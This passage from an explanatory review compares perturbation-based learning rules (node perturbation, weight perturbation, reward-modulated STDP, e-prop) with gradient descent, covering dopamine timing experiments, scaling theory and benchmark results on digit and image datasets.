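Direct measurements came only in the last dozen years. The best-known experiment, by Yagishita and colleagues in 2014, used cells from the striatum, a region that helps select actions and receives a lot of dopamine. The researchers released the transmitter glutamate at a single dendritic spine, a tiny bump that carries one synapse, and made the cell fire three spikes immediately afterwards. They repeated this pairing ten times in a second and used light to trigger a dopamine burst of about 0.3 seconds. After 15 repetitions of the whole sequence, the spine had grown and its synapse was stronger, but only if the dopamine started during the pairings or up to about 1 second after they ended, as Gerstner and colleagues report. Dopamine had no effect a second before the pairings began or 4 seconds after they ended.

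*Signaling models for dopamine-dependent temporal contiguity in striatal synaptic plasticity* (Urakubo, Yagishita and colleagues, 2020) puts this window at about 2 seconds and simulates the chemistry behind it. In the model, an enzyme called AC1 detects the coincidence of paired spikes and dopamine. The spikes let calcium into the spine, which prepares AC1 after a delay of about 0.3 seconds. Dopamine can then activate the enzyme until the preparation wears off over about 2 seconds, which explains why dopamine has to come second. The researchers chose those two time constants to fit the window, so the model offers a possible mechanism but does not independently predict the window's length. A drug that inhibits AC1 blocked the chemical response in the spines, which separately supports the enzyme's involvement.

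The same model also suggests how the striatum might learn when an expected reward fails to appear. Dopamine release drops for 0.4 to 2 seconds when this happens. A second class of striatal cells has a different dopamine receptor, and in the simulation their synapses strengthened when such a dip followed the paired spikes. The two cell types could then respond to the positive and negative halves of the signal.

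The time window differs between brain regions, so the 1 or 2 seconds measured in the striatum are not a general property of dopamine. In slices of visual and prefrontal cortex, noradrenaline strengthened synapses when it arrived up to 5 seconds after paired spikes, but not 10 seconds after. Serotonin weakened them when it arrived up to 2.5 seconds after spikes in the opposite order, but not 5 seconds after. Dopamine had no effect in visual cortex, though it helped strengthen synapses in frontal cortex. In the hippocampus, dopamine that arrived a minute after the spikes still turned weakening into strengthening.

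In all these experiments, the researchers imposed the cell's activity. The results are strong evidence that synapses keep a trace of paired activity, but they do not show whether the trace records all of that activity or only the unexpected part, which is what node perturbation requires.

### Activity or fluctuations

The difference matters when an animal does more than one task. Suppose a neuron has one active input, with an activity of 1, and its output varies between 4.9 and 5.1. Easy trials have an average reward of 8 and equally common hard trials have an average reward of 2, so a single running average settles at 5. On easy trials, higher output slightly increases the reward, which is 8.1 when the output is 5.1 and 7.9 when it is 4.9. The table gives the weight change on easy trials for four versions of the rule, with a learning rate of 1.

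| Baseline | Multiplied by | Change at output 5.1 | Change at output 4.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (all trials) | Output | +15.81 | +14.21 | +15.01 |
| 8 (easy trials) | Output | +0.51 | −0.49 | +0.01 |
| 5 (all trials) | Fluctuation of ±0.1 | +0.31 | −0.29 | +0.01 |
| 8 (easy trials) | Fluctuation of ±0.1 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

The correct average is +0.01, because more output brings more reward. The first rule adds a drift about 1,500 times as large. The synapse would grow just as fast if the neuron were slightly harming performance, because the rule strengthens whatever is active on easy trials.

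A short formula gives the reason. For a baseline b, the average change is

average of (R − b) · H = covariance of R and H + (average R − b) · (average H)

The useful term is the covariance, which measures whether reward and activity rise and fall together. The second term disappears if the baseline equals the average reward for that kind of trial, or if H averages zero. Fluctuations average zero by definition, so if H consists of fluctuations, a poor baseline only makes each update noisier, as with REINFORCE.

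Frémaux and Gerstner conclude that a rule which uses plain activity needs a separate average of the reward for each task. If two tasks learned in parallel share one average, the network learns neither. Dopamine neurons may provide something close to a separate baseline, because their firing resembles the reward minus a prediction that can depend on what the animal sees. In *Reinforcement Learning Using a Continuous Time Actor-Critic Framework with Spiking Neurons* (2013), Frémaux, Sprekeler and Gerstner noted that models of this kind need a precise prediction error, and that nobody had yet shown how neurons would compute one.

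Even with a perfect baseline, a rule that uses plain activity is at a disadvantage. The second row of the table has the right average, but its individual changes are about 50 times larger than that average. Miconi (2017), in *Biologically plausible learning in recurrent neural networks reproduces neural dynamics*, argues that this scatter makes complex tasks almost impossible to learn. The problem is worse in recurrent networks, where a brief upward push to a neuron can feed back through the network and leave that neuron less active than usual for the rest of the trial. A rule that multiplies reward by total activity would then reinforce the long decrease instead of the push that caused it.

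### Where a synapse could find the noise

Fluctuations are therefore the better choice, but the synapse needs a way to separate them from the rest of the neuron's activity. In *Gradient learning in spiking neural networks by dynamic perturbation of conductances*, Fiete and Seung (2006) propose that the fluctuations come from a separate brain area, which they call the experimenter. It connects to each learning neuron through an extra "empiric" synapse. Random spikes through this synapse perturb the neuron's conductance, which is how easily current flows through its membrane. A third area, the critic, broadcasts the reward. Each ordinary synapse multiplies the perturbation by its own input and adds up the results over the trial. Its strength then changes by this sum × (reward − baseline).

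The rule follows the gradient even though spiking neurons are highly nonlinear. Inputs of the same type add up to a total conductance before any nonlinear step, so a small change in a synapse's weight has the same effect as a small change in conductance whenever that synapse is active. Measuring how conductance affects the reward at each moment is therefore enough to find the gradient for the weight. The rule also works in recurrent networks.

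A separate source also makes the noise easier to isolate. A conductance cannot be negative, so the perturbation always has a positive average, which the neuron has to subtract. If the experimenter fires at a steady rate, that average is constant. Noise that arises within the network has an average that changes from moment to moment, which is much harder to track. However, excitatory and inhibitory inputs act through different currents, so a neuron needs an empiric synapse of each type or a more complicated rule. Fiete and Seung developed the idea further in a model of birdsong, where a separate source of variation does exist.

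Without such a source, a neuron could compare its activity with its own recent average and treat fast deviations as noise. Legenstein, Hoerzer and Maass proposed this method, and it can train recurrent networks, but only if a reward signal indicates at every moment whether performance is improving. Miconi explains why it fails when the reward comes once, at the end. A sudden push lifts the activity above its running average, but this raises the average, so the activity falls below it when returning to normal. If the push gives a deviation of +1 followed by ten deviations of −0.1, and the input is constant, the trace adds up to zero and the record of the push is lost.

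Miconi solves this by cubing each product of input and deviation before adding it to the trace. The large deviation stays at 1, while the ten small ones shrink to −0.001 each, so the total is 0.99. Other functions that amplify large values relative to small ones also work. In a test with a single perturbation per trial, the cubed rule gave weight changes that closely matched those of node perturbation. Without the cube, the two were uncorrelated, unless the trace stopped 10 milliseconds after the perturbation, before the average could adjust.

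### What Miconi's networks learned

Miconi tested the rule on recurrent networks of 200 neurons, each of which received a random push about three times a second. In the first task, the network received two brief stimuli with a gap between them and had to indicate whether they differed. It had to store the first stimulus and combine it with the second, and its only feedback was one reward at the end of each one-second trial. The median network out of 20 reached 95% correct after 843 trials. With a one-second gap and longer stimuli, the median network took 2,230 trials. When the length of the gap varied from trial to trial, learning required a much lower learning rate and far more trials.

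The second task copied an experiment in which monkeys judged either the colour or the motion of moving dots, depending on a cue. The network received two noisy signals and had to report the average sign of the relevant one. After training, its answers followed the relevant signal and largely ignored the other. Its neurons still carried information about both, as did neurons recorded in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex. In the third task, a network of 400 neurons controlled 16 muscles of a simulated arm and learned to reach for one of two balls in about 3,000 trials. The rule also worked on the first task when each neuron was strictly excitatory or inhibitory.

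These results are impressive for a rule that receives one number per trial, but its baseline makes learning easier. Miconi keeps a separate running average for each kind of trial, which in the first task means each of the four pairs of stimuli. To use the right average, something outside the network must remember the first stimulus and tell the pairs apart, which is a large part of what the network has to learn. Miconi doubts that the cortex rewires itself this way for every new task, since people can often do a task after a single verbal instruction. He suggests that this kind of slow learning builds general abilities, which other mechanisms then adapt to a particular task.

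### Rewarding a single neuron

Another family of rules builds on spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), which experimenters had already measured at synapses. In STDP, a synapse typically strengthens if its input spike arrives just before the receiving neuron fires and weakens if it arrives just after. Reward-modulated STDP stores these changes in an eligibility trace and multiplies them by the reward minus its average.

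Legenstein, Pecevski and Maass (2008), in *A Learning Theory for Reward-Modulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity with Application to Biofeedback*, used this rule to explain an experiment by Fetz and Baker in which a reward that reaches the whole brain changed the firing of one neuron among millions. Fetz and Baker recorded a neuron in a monkey's motor cortex, showed its firing rate to the monkey on an illuminated meter, and gave the monkey food when the needle passed a threshold. Within minutes, monkeys learned to raise or lower the chosen neuron's firing. They could even drive two neighbouring neurons in opposite directions when the reward depended on the difference in their firing.

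The simulation had 4,000 spiking neurons, and all 142,813 synapses between excitatory cells received the same reward signal. Each spike of the chosen neuron produced a pulse of reward after 0.2 seconds, followed by a long, shallow dip that cancelled the pulse over time. At the chosen neuron, the pulse regularly arrived before the traces from the same spike had faded, so STDP strengthened the inputs that helped it fire. At unrelated neurons, the pulses and dips came at random times, and their effects cancelled out. Over 20 simulated minutes, the chosen neuron's rate rose from about 4 to 12 spikes a second, while the average rate of the others hardly changed. The model also reproduced the experiment with two neurons, and their firing rates reversed when the reward was reversed after ten minutes.

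Neurons that tend to fire with the chosen neuron should change with it, which may explain why its neighbours often changed too in the monkeys. The theory also gives a purpose to spontaneous firing, since a neuron that never fires has no spikes to reward. But credit assignment is easier in the model than in most behaviour, which depends on many neurons whose effects overlap. In the model, the reward follows directly from one cell's spikes a fifth of a second earlier. The model also assumes that the monkey's brain can turn a moving needle and occasional food into such a precise signal.

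Kerr, Grayden and colleagues (2014), in *Coexistence of Reward and Unsupervised Learning During the Operant Conditioning*, also found that the model works only if synapses do not change when the reward is average. If ordinary STDP continues at average reward, strengthening and weakening must balance to keep the network stable. A reward that multiplies both by the same amount keeps them balanced, so the neuron's firing rate does not rise. In a study of hippocampal cells, STDP continued without added dopamine, while in the striatum it stopped when researchers blocked dopamine receptors. Kerr and colleagues suggest separate traces for strengthening and weakening, with dopamine increasing the strengthening trace more. Their version can raise a rewarded neuron's firing rate while ordinary STDP continues, but only if the neuron fires irregularly.

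### Traces with a separate signal for each neuron

All these rules use chance variation to find out which neurons helped. *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons* keeps the traces but gives each neuron its own teaching signal. In e-prop, the weight from neuron i to neuron j changes by

Δw = −η · (sum over time of Lⱼ · eⱼᵢ)

The trace eⱼᵢ measures how a small change in the weight would affect the firing of neuron j through that neuron's own internal state. The synapse can update it forward in time, without noise. The learning signal Lⱼ measures how neuron j's firing affects the loss. With the exact Lⱼ, the formula gives the same gradient as backpropagation through time. But the exact signal includes a spike's effect on other neurons' later spikes, which have not happened yet. E-prop leaves this part out and uses only the current errors at the outputs,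 each multiplied by a feedback weight for neuron j. These weights can match the forward weights, stay random, or start random and change through learning.

The approximation reduces accuracy only slightly in some tasks. On a standard speech test with 630 speakers, the network had to identify which of 61 speech sounds it was hearing in every 10-millisecond slice. E-prop came close to backpropagation through time, although it learned more slowly. In the cue-counting task, each trial lasted 2.25 seconds and the learning signals were zero until the last 0.15 seconds, long after the cues had gone. The network could still learn because some of its neurons become harder to excite for a while after they fire. This slow change preserves information about the cues, and the traces include it. Without these neurons, even backpropagation through time could not train the network, so bridging the delay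 depends on the neurons as well as the learning rule.

E-prop needs a feedback connection to every neuron, even in its random version. Barretto-Bittar, Levina and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion of Neuromodulators for Temporal Credit Assignment*, asked what happens when only 10% of these connections exist. They placed spiking neurons on a grid and let the learning signal spread from the cells that receive it directly, much as a neuromodulator spreads through the fluid between cells. At each time step, 75% of a cell's signal remains and is divided equally among the cell and its eight neighbours, so a signal of 1 becomes about 0.083 in each of the nine cells. Neurons with no feedback connection learn from the signal that spreads to them.

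They compared the networks on producing a wavy signal, matching two cues across a delay and counting cues. Over 20 runs of each task, e-prop learned better with diffusion than without it, and backpropagation through time learned better still. Diffusion helped about as much in networks with random connections as in those where neighbours in the grid were usually connected, so its benefit does not seem to depend on neighbours needing similar corrections. The leaked signal may instead help in the same way as random feedback weights, by giving each neuron a consistent signal of its own, even if it is not the right one.

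The diffusion in these simulations is also much faster than in a brain. Each step lasts 1 millisecond, so only about 6% of a signal is left after 10 milliseconds, and less than 1% is left after 50 milliseconds even with the slowest decay that Barretto-Bittar and colleagues tried. Real dopamine bursts last 0.3 to 1 second. A signal that slow would mix errors from many moments, which is a particular problem for tasks such as the wavy signal, where the error changes continuously.

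## How much slower is perturbation than gradient descent?

Noisy baselines and late rewards slow perturbation down, but it is slower than gradient descent even without them. Werfel and colleagues calculated the difference in speed for one layer of linear neurons with a noiseless baseline and immediate reward, a case simple enough to solve exactly.

### Progress and damage in one step

The layer has N inputs and M outputs. A teacher network with fixed weights provides the target for every input, so the learner could reach zero error by matching the teacher's weights. Let W be the matrix of differences between the learner's weights and the teacher's. For an input x, the output errors are Wx and the loss is ½|Wx|². Each example is a new random input whose entries are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average loss is then ½‖W‖², where ‖W‖² is the sum of the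 squared entries of W, so we only need to track ‖W‖².

An update ΔW changes it to

‖W + ΔW‖² = ‖W‖² + 2W·ΔW + ‖ΔW‖²

Here W·ΔW is the sum of the products of matching entries in W and ΔW. This middle term measures progress towards the teacher. It averages −2η‖W‖² for gradient descent, node perturbation and weight perturbation, because all three follow the gradient on average. The last term, the squared length of the step, is never negative, so it works against learning. Its size differs between the rules.

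Gradient descent takes the step −ηWxxᵀ, which has a squared length of η²|Wx|²|x|². On average, |Wx|² is ‖W‖² and |x|² is N, but their product averages (N + 2)‖W‖² rather than N‖W‖² because large inputs tend to produce large errors. Node perturbation replaces the M errors with an estimate based on M random numbers. With Gaussian noise, the estimate's squared length is on average M + 2 times that of the true errors. Weight perturbation estimates all MN slopes from MN random numbers, which multiplies the average squared length by MN + 2.

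If the noise is small, each example therefore multiplies the average loss by

1 − 2η + Dη²

where D depends on the rule. Learning converges if this factor is below 1, which requires a learning rate below 2/D. The fastest learning comes at half that limit, where the factor is 1 − 1/D.

| Rule | D | Largest stable learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | N + 2 | 2/(N + 2) |
| Node perturbation | (M + 2)(N + 2) | 2/((M + 2)(N + 2)) |
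| Weight perturbation | (MN + 2)(N + 2) | 2/((MN + 2)(N + 2)) |

In a large network, node perturbation is therefore about M times slower than gradient descent, and weight perturbation is about N times slower than node perturbation.

### Signal and noise

Werfel and colleagues split each update into a signal, which is the average update, and noise, which is the rest. *Scalable Perturbation Learning for Online Self-Supervised Learning in Echo State Networks* (Yamada and Fujiwara, 2026) gives a general formula in which the squared length of the noise is (d + μ − 2) times that of the signal. Here d is the number of random numbers the rule draws, and μ depends on the shape of their distribution. It is 3 if the numbers are Gaussian and 1 if they have a fixed size and random sign.

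The earlier example with two outputs used perturbations of ±0.1, so d is 2, μ is 1 and the noise in the estimate should be as long as the signal. The gradient was (3, −1), whose squared length is 10, and the four estimates in that table miss it by an average squared distance of 10.02. The extra 0.02 comes from curvature. With 25 outputs and Gaussian perturbations, the noise in a node perturbation update is about 5 times as long as the signal. Weight perturbation with 20 inputs and 25 outputs draws 500 random numbers, so its noise is about 22 times as long as the signal.

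The learning rate has to fall by a factor of about 500 to compensate for this, because the damage grows with the squared length of the step. Cauwenberghs had argued that the largest learning rate falls with the square root of the number of random numbers, which would make it only 22 times lower.

Perturbing all the weights at once does not avoid this slowdown. If weight perturbation tested a single weight per example, the other weights would add no noise, and the learning rate could be about MN times higher. But each weight would be tested only once in MN examples. In the journal version of their paper, Werfel and colleagues report that parallel perturbation is still faster, but only by a factor that does not depend on the size of the network.

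### Twenty inputs and 25 outputs

With N = 20 and M = 25, D is 22 for gradient descent, 594 for node perturbation and 11,044 for weight perturbation. The table shows how many examples each rule needs to cut the reducible error tenfold, first at its own best learning rate and then at a shared rate of 0.00001.

| Rule | Best learning rate | Examples at best rate | Examples at 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
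| Gradient descent | 0.045 | 50 | 115,000 |
| Node perturbation | 0.0017 | 1,370 | 115,000 |
| Weight perturbation | 0.00009 | 25,400 | 122,000 |

Werfel and colleagues simulated this network 100 times with each rule at its best rate, and the average learning curves matched the theory.

The table refers to the reducible error because the perturbation rules never reach zero error. With a clean baseline, their noise keeps the weights jittering around the solution, and the error stops falling when this jitter adds as much error per example as the gradient removes. For node perturbation at its best learning rate, the leftover error in this network is about 82σ², or 0.00008 for noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.001. Weight perturbation leaves about the same error if its noise disturbs the outputs equally.

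Halving σ cuts the leftover error to a quarter without slowing learning, since σ does not appear in D. A simulation can therefore use tiny noise, but in a brain or on a chip the noise must be large enough for its effect to stand out from other trial-to-trial variation in the result. Lowering the learning rate also reduces the leftover error, but it slows learning.

### Equal speed at a small learning rate

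The last column of the table seems to contradict the one before it. When the three rules share the same small learning rate, they learn at almost the same speed.

Both columns follow from the formula 1 − 2η + Dη². The progress term, 2η, is the same for every rule, while the damage term, Dη², grows with the square of the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the damage cancels about 5% of the progress for weight perturbation and 0.3% for node perturbation. The noise in a single update is still 22 times as long as the signal for weight perturbation and 5 times as long for node perturbation, but it points in a new direction each time, so most of it cancels over 100,000 steps while the signal adds up.

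Gradient descent loses its advantage in this comparison because it takes steps thousands of times smaller than it could, so it needs 115,000 examples to learn what it could learn in 50. The equal speeds are therefore no reason to choose perturbation for fast learning. But if something else already requires a low learning rate, such as the need to protect old memories, perturbation may add little extra learning time.

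Werfel and colleagues saw the same pattern in a nonlinear network with 10 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. At a learning rate of 0.0004, all three learning curves coincided. At 0.004, weight perturbation no longer reached a low error, and at 0.04 node perturbation failed too.

### Why simple tasks narrow the gap

The theory assumes something close to the worst case, in which the inputs vary equally in every direction and every output matters equally. Real inputs are usually more repetitive. Suppose the 20 inputs in the example vary in only 5 independent directions. N then falls to 5 in all the formulas, and gradient descent needs about 15 examples for a tenfold improvement, node perturbation 430 and weight perturbation 2,050. Weight perturbation still adds noise to all 500 weights, but only 125 combinations of them affect the outputs. It is now about 140 times slower than gradient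 descent, down from about 500.

Node perturbation is M + 2 times slower than gradient descent, where M is the number of outputs. The gap shrinks when few outputs matter, but simpler inputs don't reduce it. With a single output, node perturbation is only 3 times slower, however many inputs there are. Yamada and Fujiwara exploit this dependence on outputs by perturbing only the low-dimensional part of a problem.

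The argument also applies to nonlinear networks. To a good approximation, noise in an update raises the loss only to the extent that the loss curves upwards in the direction of the noise. A network with many more weights than its task requires has many directions in which the loss is nearly flat, so much of the noise does no immediate harm. This may partly explain why Oripov and colleagues found that larger networks often reached a target accuracy sooner, even though they took longer to estimate the gradient accurately.

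### Deep networks

Hiratani, Mehta and colleagues (2022), in *On the Stability and Scalability of Node Perturbation Learning*, and its supplement, extended the theory to networks with hidden layers. Every neuron's noise now interferes with every other neuron's estimate, including those in other layers. If a network has k layers of n neurons and the gradient is equally long in each layer, the cosine of the angle between a typical update and the exact one is about

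1/√(kn + 2)

An update at 90 degrees to the gradient would make no progress. The angle for node perturbation is 84 degrees with one layer of 100 neurons, 87 degrees with three such layers, and 89 degrees with three layers of 1,000 neurons each.

In the analysis of a linear network with one wide hidden layer, the shortest possible learning time hardly depends on the width of that layer, even though these angles suggest that wide networks should learn extremely slowly. A layer 1,000 times wider needs a learning rate about 10 times lower, but the noise also makes the weights into the hidden layer grow until their total squared size is about 10 times larger than in the narrower network. The larger weights strengthen the hidden activity, so the output responds more to each change in the next set of weights, which compensates for the lower learning rate. The learning time still rises with the number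 of inputs and outputs.

Perturbation is still much slower than gradient descent. Dalm and colleagues summarise the results as showing that it needs 100 to 1,000 times more training cycles, depending on the network's depth and width.

Worse, the growth of the weights may not stop. If a weight changes by +0.01 or −0.01 at random, its average stays the same, but its average square rises by 0.0001 with every update, a process called a random walk, or diffusion. When the network can match its teacher perfectly, the updates shrink along with the error and the diffusion stops. But the network usually cannot reproduce everything in the targets, so some error remains on each example. Node perturbation keeps multiplying this error by fresh noise, so the weights keep moving.

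In the linear theory, the leftover error increases the squared size of the hidden layer's input weights at every update, by an amount proportional to the number of hidden neurons, the variance of the part of the targets that the network cannot reproduce, and η². The loss barely constrains this growth, because many combinations of weights in the two layers give the same output. The larger weights amplify the noise in later updates, and eventually the error rises again. Hiratani and colleagues show that node perturbation is always unstable under these conditions, while gradient descent is not. A lower learning rate only delays the failure.

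They found similar behaviour in nonlinear networks trained on motor control and image classification. Networks trained with node perturbation to classify handwritten digits improved, then got worse until they returned to their initial error. Networks trained with gradient descent either failed to learn or stayed above chance for at least 10,000 passes through the data.

Normalising the weights, which means rescaling them to limit their overall size, suppresses the instability. The rescaling changes the average update, so the rule no longer follows the gradient exactly. This bias seems acceptable, since an unbiased rule that eventually destroys what was learned is of little use to an animal. But the simple rule, despite its proof of correctness, needs an extra mechanism to stay stable.

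### Trials that last

In all these calculations, a trial is a single moment with one input and one output, but real movements and decisions take longer. Züge, Klos and Memmesheimer (2022), in *Weight Perturbation Learning Performs Similarly or Better than Node Perturbation*, found that longer trials can remove node perturbation's advantage over weight perturbation.

In their basic task, a linear network with N inputs and M outputs turns a fixed input sequence into a target output sequence over T time steps and receives one score at the end. Weight perturbation draws noise for each weight once and keeps it for the whole trial, so it uses MN random numbers regardless of the trial's length. Node perturbation uses MT random numbers because it has to draw new noise for each output at every step. Constant noise would only test whether an output should be higher or lower on average over the trial.

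Let Nₑ be the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary during the trial. At their best learning rates, both rules multiply the reducible error by the same factor per trial:

1 − 1/(MNₑ + 2)

Weight perturbation changes all MN weights, but only MNₑ combinations of them affect the outputs. Node perturbation multiplies its noise by the input activity and adds up the products over the trial, which confines its weight changes to the same MNₑ combinations. The harmful part of the noise is therefore equally large for both methods.

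The leftover errors differ. For noise with the same variance σ² at each output, they are approximately

⅛σ²M²Nₑ for weight perturbation and ⅛σ²M²T for node perturbation

A sequence of T steps cannot vary in more than T independent directions, so weight perturbation does at least as well as node perturbation. Its noise produces only output patterns that some change in the weights could produce. Node perturbation also produces patterns that no set of weights could, and these affect the result without providing useful information. If the target contains a part that the network cannot produce, weight perturbation's final error includes this unavoidable error once, plus its usual leftover error, while node perturbation's includes the unavoidable error about twice.

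Züge and colleagues estimate that a one-second movement has between 10 and 100 independent moments, while its inputs vary in about 10 directions. Node perturbation's leftover error would then be 1 to 10 times as large as weight perturbation's. Both rules are therefore candidates for learning simple movements, but weight perturbation is better suited to longer ones. Node perturbation improves if its noise changes about as slowly as the inputs, because this reduces the effective number of time steps.

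These findings do not contradict Werfel and colleagues, whose network receives a new random input on every trial. A single input is informative about only one of the N input directions. Node perturbation changes only the weights that the input uses, but weight perturbation changes all of them, which disrupts what the network has learned about other inputs. Longer trials that cover more of the task reduce this disruption.

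The table applies the formulas of Züge and colleagues to a task with 25 outputs and 20 equally strong, non-overlapping input patterns. Each trial contains 1, 5 or all 20 patterns. The trial counts are the number of trials each rule needs to cut the reducible error tenfold at its best learning rate.

| Patterns per trial | Trials, node | Trials, weight | Patterns shown, node | Patterns shown, weight |
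|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,240 | 23,100 | 1,240 | 23,100 |
| 5 | 1,170 | 4,620 | 5,840 | 23,100 |
| 20 | 1,150 | 1,150 | 23,100 | 23,100 |

With one pattern per trial, weight perturbation needs almost 19 times as many trials as node perturbation, much as in Werfel's network, but when every trial covers the whole task, the two methods need the same number.

### Digits, drawings and drifting synapses

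Züge and colleagues then trained a network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digit images. The network received one result per batch of images, so each batch was a trial and each image a time step. After 50,000 updates, weight perturbation classified about 69% of the test images correctly with one image per batch and 92% with 1,000. Node perturbation reached about 86% at every batch size, and gradient descent reached 95% to 98%. Inoue (2026), in *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST*, quotes the averages for batches of 1,000 as 92.3% for weight perturbation and 97.7% for gradient descent.

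The linear theory explains why larger batches help only weight perturbation, but not why weight perturbation overtakes node perturbation. The number of random numbers drawn doesn't explain it either. With batches of 100, weight perturbation was more accurate even though it draws 79,510 random numbers per update and node perturbation draws 11,000. Züge and colleagues suggest that node perturbation is more sensitive to departures from a linear, single-layer network. Removing the hidden layer improved node perturbation's performance but worsened that of weight perturbation and gradient descent.

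Weight perturbation also did well on two tasks closer to what animals do. In one, a fixed recurrent network of 500 neurons drove two trainable outputs to draw a butterfly over 500 time steps. The network's activity varied mainly in about five directions, and weight perturbation drew the figure with a lower final error than node perturbation. In the other, taken from Miconi's study, a network compared two stimuli separated by a delay. Weight perturbation, node perturbation and Miconi's rule learned this task about equally well. With each rule, the median network reached perfect accuracy within 2,000 trials.

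Node perturbation and weight perturbation change synapses differently, which might help experimenters tell them apart. Node perturbation multiplies its noise by the input activity, so a synapse with a silent input does not change. Weight perturbation changes that synapse anyway. Since the change does not affect the result, nothing corrects it, and the weight drifts at random. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, can limit the drift but raises the final error.

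Synaptic changes that vary widely regardless of input activity would therefore be evidence for weight perturbation. Züge and colleagues note that synapses in real brains often change at random, independently of activity or learning. This is only weak evidence for weight perturbation, because the rule also requires a later reward to strengthen or reverse those changes.

### Updates, examples, runs and hours

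These comparisons depend on whether one counts trials or patterns. In the table of 20 patterns, putting all the patterns into each trial cuts the number of trials for weight perturbation twentyfold, but the total number of patterns presented stays at 23,100. For node perturbation, the number of trials hardly changes, so the total rises from 1,240 patterns to 23,100. The two methods then need the same number of trials because node perturbation gains little from the extra patterns in each trial.

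The MNIST results have the same ambiguity. With batches of 1,000, the 50,000 updates take 50 million image presentations, or 1,000 passes through the 50,000 images that Züge and colleagues used for training. With one image per batch, they take a single pass, after which node perturbation was at 86% accuracy and weight perturbation at 69%. Node perturbation thus learns more from a small number of images, although weight perturbation reaches a higher accuracy after the same number of updates with large batches.

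Both perturbation rules run the network forward twice per example, which takes about as much computation as backpropagation's forward and backward pass. Inoue averages P noise samples before each update, which takes one clean run and P noisy runs per example and divides the variance of the estimate by P. In the network with 20 inputs and 25 outputs, averaging 26 node perturbation estimates per example would cut the number of examples from 1,370 to about 100. Each example would then need 27 runs instead of 2, so the total would stay at about 2,700 runs.

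For an animal, the main constraint is the time spent on attempts. Its neurons work in parallel, so a larger network does not make each attempt longer, though it might on a computer. A one-second movement also takes one second whether we divide it into 10 time steps or 100. But the animal has to look at separate images one at a time, and at one image a second, 50 million images would take 19 months without a break.

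Suppose an animal trains 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each, makes one attempt per second and receives a new random input every time. If all the neurons affect the result equally, a tenfold improvement with node perturbation takes about 2.3 million attempts by Werfel's formula, or 27 days of continuous practice. If the inputs vary in only 10 independent directions, the same improvement takes about 28,000 attempts, or just under 8 hours. A baseline as noisy as the one Hara and colleagues analysed would roughly double both times.

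## How well do perturbation rules train real networks?

The scaling theory mostly concerns speed, so it doesn't settle whether a perturbation rule could match backpropagation's accuracy given enough time. On MNIST, weight perturbation came close. Inoue used it to train a network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, the same size as the one Züge and colleagues had trained to about 92%. After 450,000 updates, Inoue's network classified about 97% of the test images correctly, while backpropagation peaked between 97.5% and 98%.

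Reaching that accuracy took 450,000 updates on batches of 4,000 or 10,000 images, which is 30,000 or 75,000 passes through the 60,000 training images. At one image per second, 30,000 passes would take 57 years. After ten passes, weight perturbation had reached 90.2% accuracy and backpropagation 97.4%.

Deeper networks did worse, and those with five hidden layers reached 73.1% accuracy after ten passes. In longer runs, their accuracy rose and then collapsed with batches of 4,000, but reached about 93% with batches of 10,000. Lowering the learning rate or averaging over ten noise samples per update kept them stable, but they never matched backpropagation. All the experiments in Inoue's 2026 article come from his 2023 master's thesis, and he estimated the remaining gap in the one-hidden-layer network by eye from the thesis's curves.

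### Cheap runs on a chip

The number of runs matters less if each one takes a microsecond. Oripov and colleagues simulated perturbation learning for analog hardware on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. A network with about 255,000 weights reached 91.6% accuracy whether it was trained with weight perturbation, node perturbation or backpropagation. Backpropagation needed the fewest iterations, but a chip that made a million perturbations per second would complete a billion in about 17 minutes.

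They also varied the size of the network more than a thousandfold. The time needed for an accurate estimate of the gradient grew in proportion to the number of weights for weight perturbation, and to the square root of that number for node perturbation, as theory predicts. The time needed to reach 80% accuracy varied less than tenfold. However, 80% is an easy target for a network that can reach 91.6%, and the time needed to gain the last few percentage points may grow differently. The number of clothing classes affected the training time much more than the number of weights did.

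Node perturbation's advantage over weight perturbation was smaller than the linear theory suggests. It reached 50% accuracy ten times faster, but in a network of a million weights it reached 80% only twice as fast. It was also harder to tune.

### Better estimates of the gradient

CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, is a harder test. Dalm and colleagues found that adding three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to a network with none lowered its accuracy from 38.2% to 32.2% when it was trained with node perturbation, but raised it from 39.3% to 51.5% with backpropagation.

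One remedy is to perturb a single layer per run, so that noise in the other layers cannot interfere. For a layer of n neurons, the update is

ΔW = −η · n · (E′ − E) · ξxᵀ/|ξ|²

Here |ξ|² is the sum of the squared noise values. It averages nσ², so n/|ξ|² is close to the 1/σ² of the standard rule. The main difference is that each noisy run adds noise to only one layer. This version has been proven unbiased, and its updates pointed closest to the gradient in tests. It needs one noisy run per layer plus a clean run, so a network with three hidden layers and an output layer needs five runs.

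Another version perturbs all the layers at once, but replaces the noise with the measured change in each neuron's summed input:

ΔW = −η · m · (E′ − E) · δxᵀ/|Δ|²

δ is the list of changes in one layer between the clean and the noisy run, Δ is the list of changes in the whole network, and m is the number of neurons in the network. Because δ includes noise from earlier layers, the average update turns away from the direction of steepest descent. Dalm and colleagues show that this angle is at most 90 degrees when the noise is small, so the average update does not point toward higher loss.

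A cell or a chip could use this version without isolating its own noise, because it only has to compare its activity in two runs with the same input, and both can be noisy. When both runs were noisy, this version learned almost as well as when one was noise-free, whereas the standard rule learned more slowly and became unstable late in training.

### What decorrelation adds

Changing the inputs of each layer produced the largest improvement. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness. If a neuron's weights from two such pixels rise together, its summed input changes a lot, but if one rises and the other falls, the sum hardly changes. The loss therefore curves steeply in some directions and gently in others. A learning rate low enough for the steep directions makes progress very slow in the gentle ones.

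Decorrelation evens out these directions. Before each layer, a table R converts the input x into x* = Rx, and R itself changes by

R ← R − α(x*x*ᵀ − D)R

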